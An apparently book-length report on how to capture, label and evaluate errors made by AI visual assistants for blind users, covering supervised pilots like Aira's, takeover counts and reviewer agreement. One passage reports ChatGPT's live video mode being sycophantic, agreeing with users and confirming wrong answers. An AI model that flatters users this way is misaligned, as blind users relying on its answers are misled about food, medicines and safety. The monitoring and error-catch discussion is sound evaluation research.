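A case from a photo app is a picture and what the user asks about it, but live video has no such clear unit. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, had eight blind or low-vision people try ChatGPT's live video mode, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. Each had two hours to attempt tasks such as telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room and walking to a sheltered bench. Two researchers stayed with them and stepped in when safety required it. Because the researchers chose the tasks, the study offers little evidence of what people would use live video for, but it does show how they use it.

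ChatGPT did well when the scene stayed still. It correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa from a set of three, and it talked one man through tilting a wrapper to get rid of the glare. But all eight participants tried to get a running description as things moved, and none succeeded. One man said he would turn a spice bottle slowly and asked ChatGPT to tell him when the label came into view. It agreed, but said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. He concluded that it could not read the label.

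That conclusion was reasonable, but the system was silent because it gave information only in reply to a prompt. Its designers had assumed a conversation in which people take turns. When another participant said he suspected that it worked this way, ChatGPT told him it could describe what it saw as he moved the camera, without further questions. It then described one view and stopped. Participants adapted by asking repeatedly. One woman asked 18 times whether the umbrella was in view before the system found it.

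The directions were mostly inaccurate or vague. ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forwards and the researchers' video showed no staircase there. Participants used the directions to supplement their hearing and their canes. One participant with some remaining sight found the exit because ChatGPT told her to head for the bright area and she could hear people coming in.

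Chang and colleagues also report that the system assumed its users could see. It asked them to check things visually or suggested that they get help from a sighted person. Participants learned to tell it that they were blind, but it never fully adapted. A blind person who asks "Is this better?" after moving the camera depends on an honest answer, but the system was also sycophantic. It tended to agree with users, which sometimes led it to confirm things that were wrong.

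The safety notice was the clearest example of a broken assumption. When a user opened the video mode, the screen briefly showed a warning against using it for navigation or for decisions about health and safety. Screen readers could not read the warning aloud, so although OpenAI had foreseen the hazard, its warning was inaccessible to the people most at risk.

Newer systems may have fixed some of these problems. Aira and Google DeepMind have evaluated a feature that speaks unprompted when the scene changes, as Chang's participants wanted. It may still give poor directions, and could give more of them because users don't have to ask for them.

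Assembling or setting up a product involves similar problems over many steps. *Lost in Instructions*, a 2026 study from Stony Brook University, looked at how blind people use AI apps to follow product manuals. According to ZDNet Korea, the researchers interviewed 15 people, then watched seven others try to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set up and repair a timer and an alarm clock. They allowed four times as long as a sighted person needs. Of the seven, 14% finished the ring light, which would be one person, and nobody finished any of the other three tasks.

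About 80% of the AI responses reportedly relied on colours, printed labels or diagrams, even after participants had said they were blind and asked for descriptions of things they could feel. The AI also changed its names for parts, calling the same one a "rectangular mesh", then a "shelf", then a "black panel". According to the article, 64% of responses contained something invented. One participant searched a device by hand for a button that did not exist.

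These figures need checking against the paper. ZDNet Korea credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT with helping to write the article, and its opening claim that no participant completed a task with AI help alone is hard to reconcile with the 14% figure. The apps also ran on older models; Be My AI used GPT-4 at the time. But this kind of failure is believable, and the changing names would be hard to catch with a test that scores one answer at a time, because each name is an acceptable description of the part. The error appears only when the user is holding what they thought was the mesh and the app tells them to attach the shelf.

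### What a wrong answer leads to

Designers tend to picture an error as something the user notices and corrects. Respondents to Garg's survey described errors that caused trouble or nearly did. An app told one person that a can of pears was a can of peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches and could have eaten them if the app had made the opposite mistake. For another person, an app recognised a bottle of lotion but got the variety wrong. The lotion left a white cast on their skin, which they learned of only when someone told them. Several respondents said apps had given them the wrong names for medicines. One discovered the error by calling the pharmacy after a prescription seemed to be lasting too long.

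Absurd errors are much safer than near misses of this kind. Survey respondents also reported captions that described green beans as spark plugs and a pair of boots as food, which nobody would act on. Garg and colleagues note that partly correct captions are harder for blind people to assess. They are also harder for the usual automatic scoring methods, which compare a caption's wording with a reference text and would give "canned peaches" a high score for a can of pears.

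People's own sense of the risks is not a reliable guide to where the errors will be. The survey asked whether respondents would use AI, human help or both for nine tasks. The shares who would mostly or always use AI alone were:

- 69% for reading a food label
- just over 45% for reading a medicine label
- 37% for checking allergens
- about 27% for checking an expiry date

Respondents were therefore more willing to rely on AI for medicines than for expiry dates, although several AI tools warn against using them for medicines. This may be because a photo of a medicine box usually includes its name in large print, whereas an expiry date can be anywhere on a package. Privacy may also be a reason. Nearly half of the respondents were willing to rely on AI for dangerous questions that a developer might assume they would save for a human. More than half also said that they rarely or never had a sighted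 person verify what the app told them about a product.

In the two diary studies, participants mostly caught errors when they already knew something about the answer. When Be My AI read the date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the user knew the salad could not be that old. An app told another man that there was no blue mould on his cheese, but a friend nearby could see it. A few of Zamiri Zeraati's participants accepted wrong answers about microwave panels and washing-machine dials, where checking was difficult. The same mistake can therefore be harmless or serious depending on what the user knows and who else is in the room, neither of which is visible in the photo.

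### Speech and feeding

Other assistive systems show some of the same differences. In speech recognition, the equivalent of the clean photo is a sentence read aloud from a page in a quiet room. The speaker does not have to work out what to say, and nobody interrupts. Condado and Lobo tested only sentences of this kind, so the error rate in conversation could be quite different. Errors usually have milder consequences than a misread label, though, because Condado hears many of them immediately.

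With feeding robots, the differences have more to do with interaction. In *WAFFLE*, the robot stopped when users opened their mouths early, whereas a human caregiver would probably take this as a sign to hurry up. The user can usually see such a mistake and take some control, as Nanavati and colleagues recommend. A supervisor can help more when a label is misread for a blind person, who cannot see the mistake.

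### What eight or twenty people can show

Small studies are much better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out. One woman asking about an umbrella 18 times is enough to show that the system does not speak unprompted. But if a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With eight participants, that chance is 83% for a problem that affects one user in five and 34% for one that affects one user in 20. The camera study, with 20 people, had an 18% chance of including anyone with a problem that affects one user in 100, and a service with 10,000 users would have 100 such people.

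Having many recordings does not entirely make up for having few participants. Four of the 20 participants in the camera study supplied 200 of the 551 uses, while one supplied five. A potter's questions about his own sculptures are similar to each other, so they are less informative than the same number of questions from different people. In the Be My AI diaries, a cluster of 53 short, unsuccessful conversations came from only about half of the participants. It is hard to tell whether the others took better photos, asked easier questions or just didn't notice the errors.

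The participants were also unusual. Everyone in the camera study was an expert user of such apps. Garg's respondents had to use AI image descriptions regularly to qualify, and more than 80% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The studies therefore miss people who tried one of these apps, got a wrong answer and deleted it, as well as people who never learned to use one. Beginners would probably take worse photos and be slower to suspect a mistake. But experts may attempt harder things, so the error rates might not be higher for everyone else.

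Taking part in a study also changes what people do. The camera app sent participants daily reminders to use it, and Zamiri Zeraati's participants had a quota of 25 conversations. About 6% of the uses in the camera study were attempts to find out what the app could do. Most of the Be My AI conversations took place indoors, in familiar surroundings, when the person was not in a hurry. That may be how people normally use the app, but it is also when participants would have time to meet a quota, and people in a hurry would be unlikely to stop and fill in a diary.

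## Capturing cases while a human is watching

A supervised phase can involve far more people than a typical user study, so it can reveal rarer problems. More than 1,000 blind and low-vision people tried Aira's AI interpreter in everyday situations, according to SMARTmania's *Gemini a asistované vidění*, a Czech article from October 2026. But a problem reaches the evaluation set only if a person or software selects the session and someone saves the recording. The main routes for this, called capture channels, are takeovers, user reports, automatic flags and random audits.

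### Takeovers

In the National Federation of the Blind's May 2025 podcast episode *Google and Aira announce an AI visual interpretation pilot*, Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, said that a human interpreter takes over if the AI invents something that could cause a problem, if the user seems to be getting frustrated, or if the user asks.

Takeovers catch errors that a sighted person can see and the user can't, like the creased milk carton. They also tend to come with a correct answer, because the interpreter finishes the task and the recording includes what they said.

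Takeovers don't capture problems that the interpreter overlooks or considers too minor to interrupt. Otillio gives the example of an AI that tells someone to turn a can to the left when the ingredients are closer on the right. The user finds the ingredients eventually, so an interpreter probably wouldn't step in. Hundreds of such mistakes would make the system tiring to use without causing any takeovers. Some takeovers also reveal little about the AI's accuracy, such as when the user wants help editing a PDF, which Aira's AI does not support. The interpreter should therefore note the reason for each takeover.

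This channel is expensive because it occupies a person for the whole of every call, and Semafor reports that Aira has had ongoing trouble finding qualified people. But if the interpreter is there for safety anyway, noting a reason takes only a few more seconds.

### User reports

Aira's testers rate each call, and the company may follow up with questions. According to SMARTmania, Aira's engineers examined the testers' reports and passed problems on to Google.

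Users know things a supervisor cannot see, such as whether an accurate answer was useful to them. Lynette Frison, who is blind and led the community of testers, found that the testers disagreed about what makes a good description. Some wanted faster speech, some wanted more detail and others wanted less, and an interpreter listening to the same call would have had to guess what each tester preferred.

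The main weakness of user reports is that people can't report errors they never discover. They discover other errors late, like the survey respondent who learned of a medicine mix-up only when a prescription seemed to be lasting too long. By then, the developer may have deleted the recording. Reports cost the developer little, but they take users' time, and people who enjoy giving feedback will submit a disproportionate number of them.

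### Automatic flags

Software can also select sessions for review, using signals such as low confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word it produces, and the software can flag an answer if the probabilities fall below some threshold. This may catch a date with a blurred digit that could be a 3 or an 8, but it will miss errors made with high confidence.

A repeated question is another signal. The woman who asked ChatGPT 18 times whether an umbrella was in view would have triggered it early on. But people also repeat questions for reassurance. Otillio expects that someone walking through a market might ask whether the AI is still looking for bananas, even if it is working properly. The signal also misses wrong answers that users believe, since they have no reason to ask again.

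Repeated questions will be a less useful signal for systems that speak unprompted. Infobae reports that Aira's newer prototype points out things such as a garment on the floor as they come into view. If it fails to mention the garment, the user has no question to repeat.

A developer can also run a second model on the same video and flag any disagreement. Jonathan Mosen, who presents the podcast, described asking an AI app how much charge was left in his power bank. The app reported a full battery, but a sighted person in the room said it was at 82%. Mosen then tried the other AI services, and only one got it right. Comparing the original app with that one would have flagged the error, but comparing it with another app that also reported 100% would not. Running a second model also adds computing costs and may mean sending video of someone's home to another company.

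False alarms are the main drawback of all these signals. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions contain an error, and the software flags 40% of those and 10% of the rest. Reviewers would have to watch 1,150 sessions to find 200 errors.

### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers watch a random sample of unflagged sessions. It is the only channel that does not depend on a problem having been detected at the time.

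Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are obvious, such as calling a pair of boots food, and 200 are plausible, such as a wrong date. Takeovers, reports and flags together catch 80% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the plausible ones.

| | All errors | Caught by takeovers, reports and flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Plausible | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 500 | 280 | 220 |

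Obvious errors make up 60% of all errors but 86% of those caught. Suppose a new version fixes every obvious error and none of the plausible ones. It would appear to eliminate 86% of errors when tested on the 280 recorded cases, but it would eliminate only 60% in real use. The remaining errors would also be the ones blind users are least able to detect.

Collecting more cases through the same three channels would not help, because the user, the interpreter and the software can all miss a fluent wrong answer.

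If the channels had flagged 1,500 sessions in all, including false alarms, an audit of one in ten of the other 8,500 would find about 22 errors, 16 of them plausible. That is a small number for 850 sessions, which would take about 140 hours to review at ten minutes each. But the developer can use the audit to see what the other channels are missing and then correct the proportions by weighting.

Audits still miss anything the recording does not show, such as what the user did after hanging up. They also require a stranger to watch sessions in which nobody reported a problem, which matters more once there is no interpreter on the call.

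It is unclear whether Aira does anything like this. In Double Tap's undated article *AI with a Human Touch*, Aira's Jenine Stanley says that "all of these sessions for Build AI get reviewed", referring to the company's data collection programme. Her next sentence is about personal data, so the reviews may be meant to protect privacy rather than to find errors.

### The Trusted Tester programme

Google announced its partnership with Aira at a conference in May 2025. People who wanted to test the AI interpreter answered five questions to join a waiting list, and Aira admitted a few of them at first. Danielsen reports that testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and agree to share session data with both companies.

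A silent interpreter is on every call a tester makes to the AI in the Aira app. Otillio said the interpreter is there to give feedback on the AI's weaknesses and to step in. If the user or the interpreter initiates a takeover, Aira treats the AI session as complete, and the user has to start another one for the next task. After a session, the user has 72 hours to withhold the recording from AI training. Aira also withholds any call it identifies as containing financial, medical or identifying information.

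The programme's rules have changed in some respects since 2025:

| Rule in 2025 | Known later change |
|---|---|
| An interpreter monitors every call | Less definite wording by February 2026 |
| Phone camera only, no smart glasses | Meta's glasses supported by May 2026 |
| US only, excluding Illinois and Texas | None |
| No outdoor navigation or remote control of a computer | None |
| No financial or other sensitive matters | None |
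| 72 hours to withhold a recording | None |

Aira may have changed how it monitors calls. In 2025, its sign-up page promised that a trained interpreter would monitor every call. In an unofficial copy of the page from February 2026, Aira instead offers a human who is "available to verify or take over". This could mean that an interpreter joins only on request, or it could be a friendlier description of the same arrangement. In April 2026, Aira's partner, Google DeepMind, still promised live human oversight on its project page. In December, Mediasat's *Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* (2026) reported that the newer prototype was running in a closed test alongside Aira's interpreters. If interpreters stopped watching some calls, the recordings of those calls would contain fewer takeovers whether or not the AI had improved.

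Ending the session at takeover also limits what can be learned. If an interpreter corrects the milk date straight away, nobody finds out whether the user would have questioned the answer or whether the AI would have corrected itself. The rule may discourage people who want to keep talking to the AI from asking for help.

### What the rules keep out

A case that the rules exclude cannot enter the evaluation set, however common or serious it is. Aira counts prescription details as sensitive information, so if the AI misreads the dose on a prescription label, the recording should never reach Google DeepMind. Misreading a dose is one of the most dangerous mistakes such a system can make, but a new version could pass every test in the set without anyone checking whether it reads prescriptions correctly.

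The exclusion also applies to the whole call. If a user spends 20 minutes sorting food tins and then picks up a bank letter, the part with the tins is excluded too. Aira's Alicia Omoigui told Double Tap that reading post is one of the things the system is designed for. But much post is financial or medical, so the set may contain many advertising leaflets and few of the letters people most need to read.

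Outdoor navigation is the most disputed exclusion. Mosen said it could seem patronising, because blind people are responsible for their own safety and also have their hearing and a cane. He also called it somewhat arbitrary, because a blind person could use the AI to browse a farmers' market if rain forced it indoors, but not if it stayed outside. Otillio largely accepted this. He replied that Google applies general safety policies across its products, that the main worry is crossing the street, and that the AI still had to master basic conversation. He thought the market could be allowed, because an interpreter was on every call.

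If interpreters do allow such exceptions, the written rule doesn't reliably indicate what the recordings contain. If they don't, the set will lack navigation cases. It will also have few labels photographed in bright sun, which affects tasks within the intended scope.

Excluding some states probably matters less for everyday objects, since milk cartons in Illinois are much like those in Ohio. The loss may be greater for questions about who is in the room, because Otillio believed that privacy laws were behind the exclusions, and Mosen recalled that Be My Eyes had struggled with Illinois laws about describing people. Restricting the programme to the US has a broader effect. For example, an American set would contain few dates with the day before the month, and an AI that reads 03/10 as 10 March could tell a British user in July to throw out food that is good until October. Google refined its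 later public release with blind people in India, Brazil, Japan and elsewhere, which may have filled some of these gaps.

Developers can partly compensate for the excluded calls without weakening the rules. Aira could count the calls it removes and record the task in each, to show how much is missing. It could stage some of the excluded cases with made-up prescriptions and bank statements. If users agreed, Aira could also run the model on the sensitive recordings itself and give Google DeepMind only the scores.

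### How well supervisors notice errors

Aira does not appear to have published how often its interpreters miss an error, so a count of takeovers is hard to interpret. Suppose the AI makes 50 serious errors a month. If interpreters notice 80% of them, there will be 40 takeovers. If they become less attentive and notice only 60%, there will be 30, even though the AI is no better.

Interpreters are likely to miss some of the AI's errors. An interpreter listening to an AI describe a label can follow the conversation without reading the label, which they would have to do to describe it themselves. Aira's interpreters also have to think about feedback for the developers and judge whether the user is frustrated. As the AI improves, they will hear more correct answers between errors, so staying alert may become harder just as the company starts to consider removing them. Omissions are probably the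 hardest errors to catch, because the interpreter has to notice something in the video that the AI never mentioned.

A developer can measure how often interpreters catch errors by mixing recordings that contain known errors into their shifts. This is better than planting errors in live calls, which would mislead blind users. If interpreters catch 80 out of 100 recorded errors, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Finding out whether attention declines over a shift takes more data. To reliably detect a drop from 80% in the first hour to 70% in the last, a developer would need about 290 recorded errors in each.

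Another method is to have a second person review the same sessions afterwards. Suppose the interpreters caught 40 errors and the reviewer found 45, with 30 in common. The interpreters then caught 30 of the reviewer's 45, or 67%, which suggests there were about 60 errors in total. As with the two hospital teams' lists of risks, the true catch rate is lower if both searches tend to miss the same things.

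### What to record at capture

Some information is easy to save during the session and difficult or impossible to reconstruct later:

- The input, meaning all the video and audio since the session began. Aira's AI can remember where it saw an object earlier in the call, so the last ten seconds may not explain its answer.
- The output as the user heard it, because a transcript does not show that the AI was talking over them.
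- The timing of the question, the answer and anything the user did in response. Mediasat reports that Google's Gemini 4 Live starts to reply in 0.39 seconds, compared with over a second for its predecessor, so an answer that came too late from one version might be in time from the next.
- The system version, including its settings and the device. Developers can adjust how much Gemini 4 Live "thinks" before it replies, so the model's name is not enough. A camera on someone's glasses also produces different pictures from a phone held in the hand.
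- The task, such as reading a date.
- The user's aim, such as deciding which of two cartons to open first. Aira's AI starts by asking what the user wants to do, so this may already be on the recording.

The record should also include the capture channel, the reason for any takeover, and a code that links cases from the same person without naming them. It is not clear how much of this reaches Google DeepMind. Aira says in its FAQ that it shares only the video and audio, but it also mentions "other user information" in the programme's terms.

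### Consent, bystanders and payment

Aira began collecting recordings for AI development before the AI interpreter existed. In 2024 it launched Build AI, a programme in which users who call human interpreters let the company share recordings of those calls. Otillio said Aira could not use earlier recordings because it had promised not to share them with third parties.

He also said that he wanted participants to be very conscious of what they were opting into, but they did not know who would receive their recordings. Aira's *Your Build AI Questions—Answered* described the company's partners only as major AI companies whose names were confidential. Otillio revealed in May 2025 that the partner was Google DeepMind. Some participants might have decided differently had they known, and telling them would have made their consent more meaningful.

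The terms also changed. At launch, Aira said it would not share images from Access AI, its photo-description service. It later said in the FAQ that it might share an image if the user asked a human to check the AI's description. Someone who had read only the original terms would not have expected this.

Participants can leave at any time, but Aira's *ToS Build AI* warns that information they have already provided will probably remain in use. This is understandable for training data, since it is hard to remove one person's recordings from a model already trained on them. But a developer can delete a case from an evaluation set and recalculate the scores, so there is little reason to refuse a later request for deletion.

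Bystanders have less protection. The programme's terms require the user's consent but do not mention consent from other people in view. Aira describes the calls as de-identified because it withholds the user's name and location, but a recording may still contain a visitor's face and voice. Blurring faces would help, but the developer could then no longer use the recording to test whether the AI correctly says who or what is in front of the camera. Blind users also have an interest in the AI recognising people. Otillio argued that a blind person should be able to use AI to recognise someone they have met, since a sighted person can remember a face and recognise the person later, but he acknowledged that this conflicts with widespread fears about facial recognition.

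Aira compensates participants with free minutes. Build AI originally offered ten free minutes in every half-hour, which the AI partners funded in exchange for recordings. From 4 April 2025, Aira reduced this to one free session of up to ten minutes a day. Double Tap later reported an offer of 30 free minutes, with more to follow during the year. It is hard to judge from outside whether this is fair compensation. ETV Bharat's *ಕುರುಡರಿಗೆ ಕಣ್ಣಾದ ಜೆಮಿನಿ* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed the licensing arrangements for Aira's data.

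Payment also affects what people record. Free minutes attract users who would otherwise ration their calls, and they make it worth calling about trivial things. Sensibly, the first ten minutes of a Build AI call stayed free even if Aira later found sensitive information in the call and did not share it, so users had no financial reason to hide such information. But Aira's terms also allow it to remove people who use the free minutes for prohibited purposes, which gives users a reason to avoid those tasks.

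The non-disclosure agreement makes it hard to know what testers think of these terms. Otillio said gathering feedback privately was in Aira's interest and perhaps the community's, though he conceded the second point was debatable. Mosen raised his objections just as testing began. Testers who have since had a bad experience, or who regret sharing a recording, may not be free to say so publicly.

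## Labelling a case when the user cannot see the error

Labelling a case requires knowing the right answer. A speaker knows which words they meant, and a person being fed can usually see the robot miss. When an app misreads a printed label for a blind user, someone else has to supply the right answer, usually a sighted reviewer working from the recording.

People can miss an error even when they know the correct answer. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, cite earlier research in which people overlooked more than half of speech recognition errors when they had no visual cues. A reviewer can still ask the speaker what they meant to say, but asking a blind user what was printed on a carton wouldn't help.

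### How often blind users catch errors

Hong and Kacorri tested 12 blind and low-vision people at home with 15 groceries, some of which feel alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants photographed each item with a recognition app, heard a name for it, and said whether the name was right and how sure they were. Then they went through all the items again.

The app was right 76% of the time, and participants caught an average of 49% of its errors. When they accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases. They were faster on the second attempt but no better at catching errors. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

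These participants were looking for errors and had heard a list of the 15 items beforehand, so people who aren't expecting errors might catch fewer, though people usually have some idea of what is in their own cupboards. The app was also much simpler than current ones, whose descriptions give the user more clues but also more statements to check.

The results suggest that reviewers can treat a user's complaint as good evidence of an error, but silence as only weak evidence that the answer was right. On average, each participant rejected four names, of which 3.2 were wrong, and accepted 25.5, of which 21.8 were right. Rejected names were therefore wrong about 79% of the time, while accepted names were right 86% of the time, only ten percentage points above the app's overall accuracy.

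Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they check what apps tell them. One could tell a can of beans from a can of tomatoes by shaking it. Another was told that a package might be an ice pop but could feel that it was corn on the cob. Participants also asked sighted people or tried a second app. Many misread words, such as "dot corn" at the end of a web address, were easy to correct from context.

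These methods fail when a wrong answer fits everything the user knows. One participant photographed a work document with the date 10/01 on it. Microsoft's Seeing AI app gave the due date as October 1, but the date was January 10. Users can also doubt a correct answer. A participant who worked in schools did not believe Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, and asked a colleague, who confirmed there was one.

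Participants wanted a way to challenge results directly. Some thought apps should state their confidence so that users could discard bad answers quickly, but others thought this would interrupt what they were doing. An "I doubt that" button would be simpler, and it would record when the doubt arose. The doubt may concern an earlier answer, though, which is another reason to save the whole session. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants realised that the app had misidentified a can of sparkling water only when it gave a second can the same flavour.

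### What a reviewer can judge from the camera feed

An interpreter can judge whether the AI correctly read text that is legible in the video, but they can't see anything outside the frame, feel how heavy a package is, or know what the user already knew. They also have only a few seconds to decide, whereas a reviewer can pause the recording and look up the product in it.

Even with plenty of time, sighted people can't label everything. When Garg and colleagues labelled their product photos, they searched online for products they didn't recognise, and a second researcher checked each label. They removed any photo they were unsure of or couldn't agree on. During labelling, the number of defective photos fell from 1,696 to 1,130, while all 729 clean ones stayed in. Some of the drop may have other causes, but the removals probably made the remaining photos easier to label than the ones users actually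 take.

A developer could keep such cases in the evaluation set, label them "cannot tell", and count a request for another view as the right answer. Without these cases, nothing in the set would penalise a confident guess.

Reviewers also need the right background knowledge. An American interpreter looking at 10/01 would probably have read it as October 1 too. One of Alharbi's participants had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a female figure from Cambodian dance, and Seeing AI described the figure as an animal. Any sighted reviewer could have seen this was wrong, but many could not have described it correctly.

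### A label scheme

In another invented case, a user is cooking for a friend and asks the AI whether a jar of curry sauce contains nuts. Half of the ingredients list curves out of view. The AI says the sauce contains no nuts. The interpreter takes over and asks the user to turn the jar, and the word "cashews" appears.

The reviewer first writes down what the AI should have said, which was that it could see only part of the list and needed her to turn the jar. They then fill in seven fields.

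| Field | What to record | Label for the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the user was trying to do | Check a sauce for nuts before cooking for a friend |
| Assumption broken | The design assumption that did not hold | The whole ingredients list is in view |
| Error type | What was wrong with the answer | False statement, based on part of the text |
| Severity | The worst outcome that was reasonably likely | High, because the friend may have an allergy |
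| Could the user have noticed? | Any clue available before harm occurred | Unlikely, although she knew she had not turned the jar |
| Cause | The best explanation, and how sure the reviewer is | Curved label, and no check for the end of the list (fairly sure) |
| Counterfactual label | What would have happened without the takeover | She would probably have used the sauce |

The task field should describe the user's aim, because a question's importance can depend on why the user asked it. If this user had wanted nuts in her curry, the wrong answer would have been a nuisance at most.

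A developer could start with the error categories in the survey by Garg and colleagues. Respondents rated how often they encountered each kind of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that left out critical information rated highest, at 3.82, followed by partly correct captions at 3.32 and inaccurate ones at 3.24. Completely made-up captions rated lowest, at 2.66, but users can only report errors they know about. The scheme also needs categories for answers that come too late and for needless refusals.

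Severity should depend on what could reasonably have happened. If the friend turns out to have no allergy, that is luck, and the next user's friend may have one. It also helps to score severity separately from whether the user could have noticed the error, as the hospital teams did.

The reviewer's explanation of an error is often a guess. Here the developer could test it by filming the same jar with the label laid flat. If the AI then finds the cashews, the missing text probably caused the error. If it still says there are no nuts, the reviewer's explanation was wrong, and better camera guidance would not have fixed the problem.

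### Why a takeover is not proof of failure

The counterfactual label is the hardest to get right because no one can observe what would have happened without the takeover. The takeover may have been unnecessary, as when an interpreter misreads a date that the AI got right. A takeover can even cause a failure, for example by interrupting correct directions so that the user loses their place.

Robot experiments offer some evidence on how often this matters, because researchers can repeat the same task with and without a supervisor. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot attempt 200 kitchen scenes alone, then again from the same starting points while a supervising AI model, GPT-6 Astra, checked its progress through the cameras. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, Astra could reword the instruction or briefly take control.

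The robot completed 115 scenes alone and 141 under supervision. With supervision, it completed 37 scenes it had failed alone, but failed 11 it had completed alone. The supervising model had intervened in all 11, with nine takeovers and two rewordings. In three of those scenes, it tried to correct a grasp and missed, and the software then kept the gripper closed, so it couldn't try again.

Shen and colleagues say the losses alone are not enough to establish that an intervention caused any of these failures, because the robot failed the same 11 scenes in a control without a supervising model. In that control, software merely repeated the original instruction at regular intervals.

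In the control, the robot failed 19 scenes it had completed on its first solo attempt and completed 17 it had failed. The outcome changed in 36 of the 200 scenes without any supervision, although repeating the instruction or running the test on a different machine may have contributed. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in any particular scene.

With that caution, the results show that a count of takeovers could be misleading. The supervising model took over in 65 scenes, and the robot had completed 14 of these alone. Labelling all 65 as tasks that the robot would have failed would therefore have been wrong for roughly a fifth of them. In another 36, the robot failed both alone and with the takeover, so a takeover doesn't show that the supervisor solved the problem either.

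### Estimating what would have happened

Restarting many times from the moment in question gives a better estimate. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot every few steps. They then restarted it from those points with small random disturbances, and either let it continue or made it perform a scripted recovery. They ran each option four times at first, and up to 16 times where the result was close.

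A point in a run counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least 50%. In one group of 66 failed runs, 14 contained a point from which the robot could have recovered by simply continuing. The number rose to 34 if a scripted recovery was also available. Whether the robot would have recovered therefore depends on the point being judged and what the alternative is. For an assistive system, the reviewer should specify the alternative, such as the AI continuing with no human on the line.

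Needless interventions also do harm, which a developer will miss if it counts every takeover as a success for the supervisor. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, point out that one unnecessary intervention can spoil an otherwise successful run. They used successful runs to set their robot's alarm threshold, to limit the chance of a false alarm in a similar run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that, if each false alarm made the robot start again, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would waste more than it saved once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of otherwise successful runs. Interrupting a correct answer about a food label does much less harm, but it still wastes time and may teach the user to distrust good answers.

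A developer can only partly apply the restart method to the curry sauce. It can run the AI on the recording up to the interruption 20 times and count how often it says there are no nuts, but it can't rerun the user's response. Suppose the AI gives the false answer in 18 of the 20 runs, or 90%, and reviewers think there is an 80% chance that she would have believed it and used the sauce. The estimated chance of failure is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The 80% is a judgement, so the developer should record who made it and why. Since Hong and Kacorri's participants caught about half of the errors, reviewers shouldn't assume that users would catch all of them or none.

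The developer could also ask the user, preferably on the same day. Once she knows about the cashews, she may sincerely believe that she would have turned the jar, so it would be better to ask what she normally does after getting such an answer. If users have agreed to it, interpreters could also wait a few seconds before stepping in on harmless errors. This would show how often users question a wrong answer and how often the AI corrects itself. The results might not apply to dangerous errors, where users may be more careful, but the interpreter has to step in immediately in those cases.

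### Measuring agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers often disagree, a developer can't rely on either one's labels alone. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases they label the same way, but this can be high by chance if one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two reviewers watch 100 takeovers and decide whether each session would have failed without the interpreter.

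| | Reviewer B: failure | Reviewer B: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: failure | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| Reviewer A: no failure | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agreed on 75 cases. Reviewer A chose "failure" in 75% of cases and Reviewer B in 80%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "failure" in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of cases and "no failure" in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%. They would therefore have agreed on 65% of cases by chance.

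Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these reviewers' agreement is poor. If each had chosen "failure" half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5.

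Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but works for any number of reviewers, even if some skip cases. Garg and colleagues had four researchers judge the same 200 captions before dividing up the rest, and reported an alpha of 0.859, which is high. The judgement was fairly clear-cut, though, because the researchers only had to decide whether a caption matched a verified product, brand and variety. They had also removed the photos they couldn't agree on. Reviewers judging severity or what would have happened without a takeover will probably agree less, so a developer should report agreement separately for each field.

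Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two American reviewers could both read 10/01 as October 1, which would raise their kappa while leaving the case mislabelled. A third American reviewer would probably misread the date the same way, so checking it with the user's employer would be more useful.

### When reviewers disagree for good reasons

Some disagreement comes from differences in what people want. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said that Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but not "wrong enough to call it wrong". Under Garg and colleagues' rules, a caption with the wrong variety would have been incorrect. Both standards are reasonable, since the variety hardly matters to someone who just wants lunch but may matter a great deal to someone with an allergy.

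A majority vote would hide this difference. If six blind reviewers consider an error serious and four consider it trivial, the record should include all ten judgements. The developer can then see which groups of users a new version helps. A majority vote is easier to defend for factual questions, such as whether the jar lists cashews, but even there a minority may have seen something the others missed.

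It makes sense to divide the work in a similar way. Sighted reviewers can describe what was in the video, while blind reviewers can better judge whether a user could have noticed an error and how much trouble it would have caused. Alharbi and colleagues acknowledge that being sighted was a limitation when they analysed their interviews. Paying blind reviewers would cost more than leaving these judgements to whoever labels the images, but sighted reviewers' guesses about what a blind person would notice could be systematically wrong.

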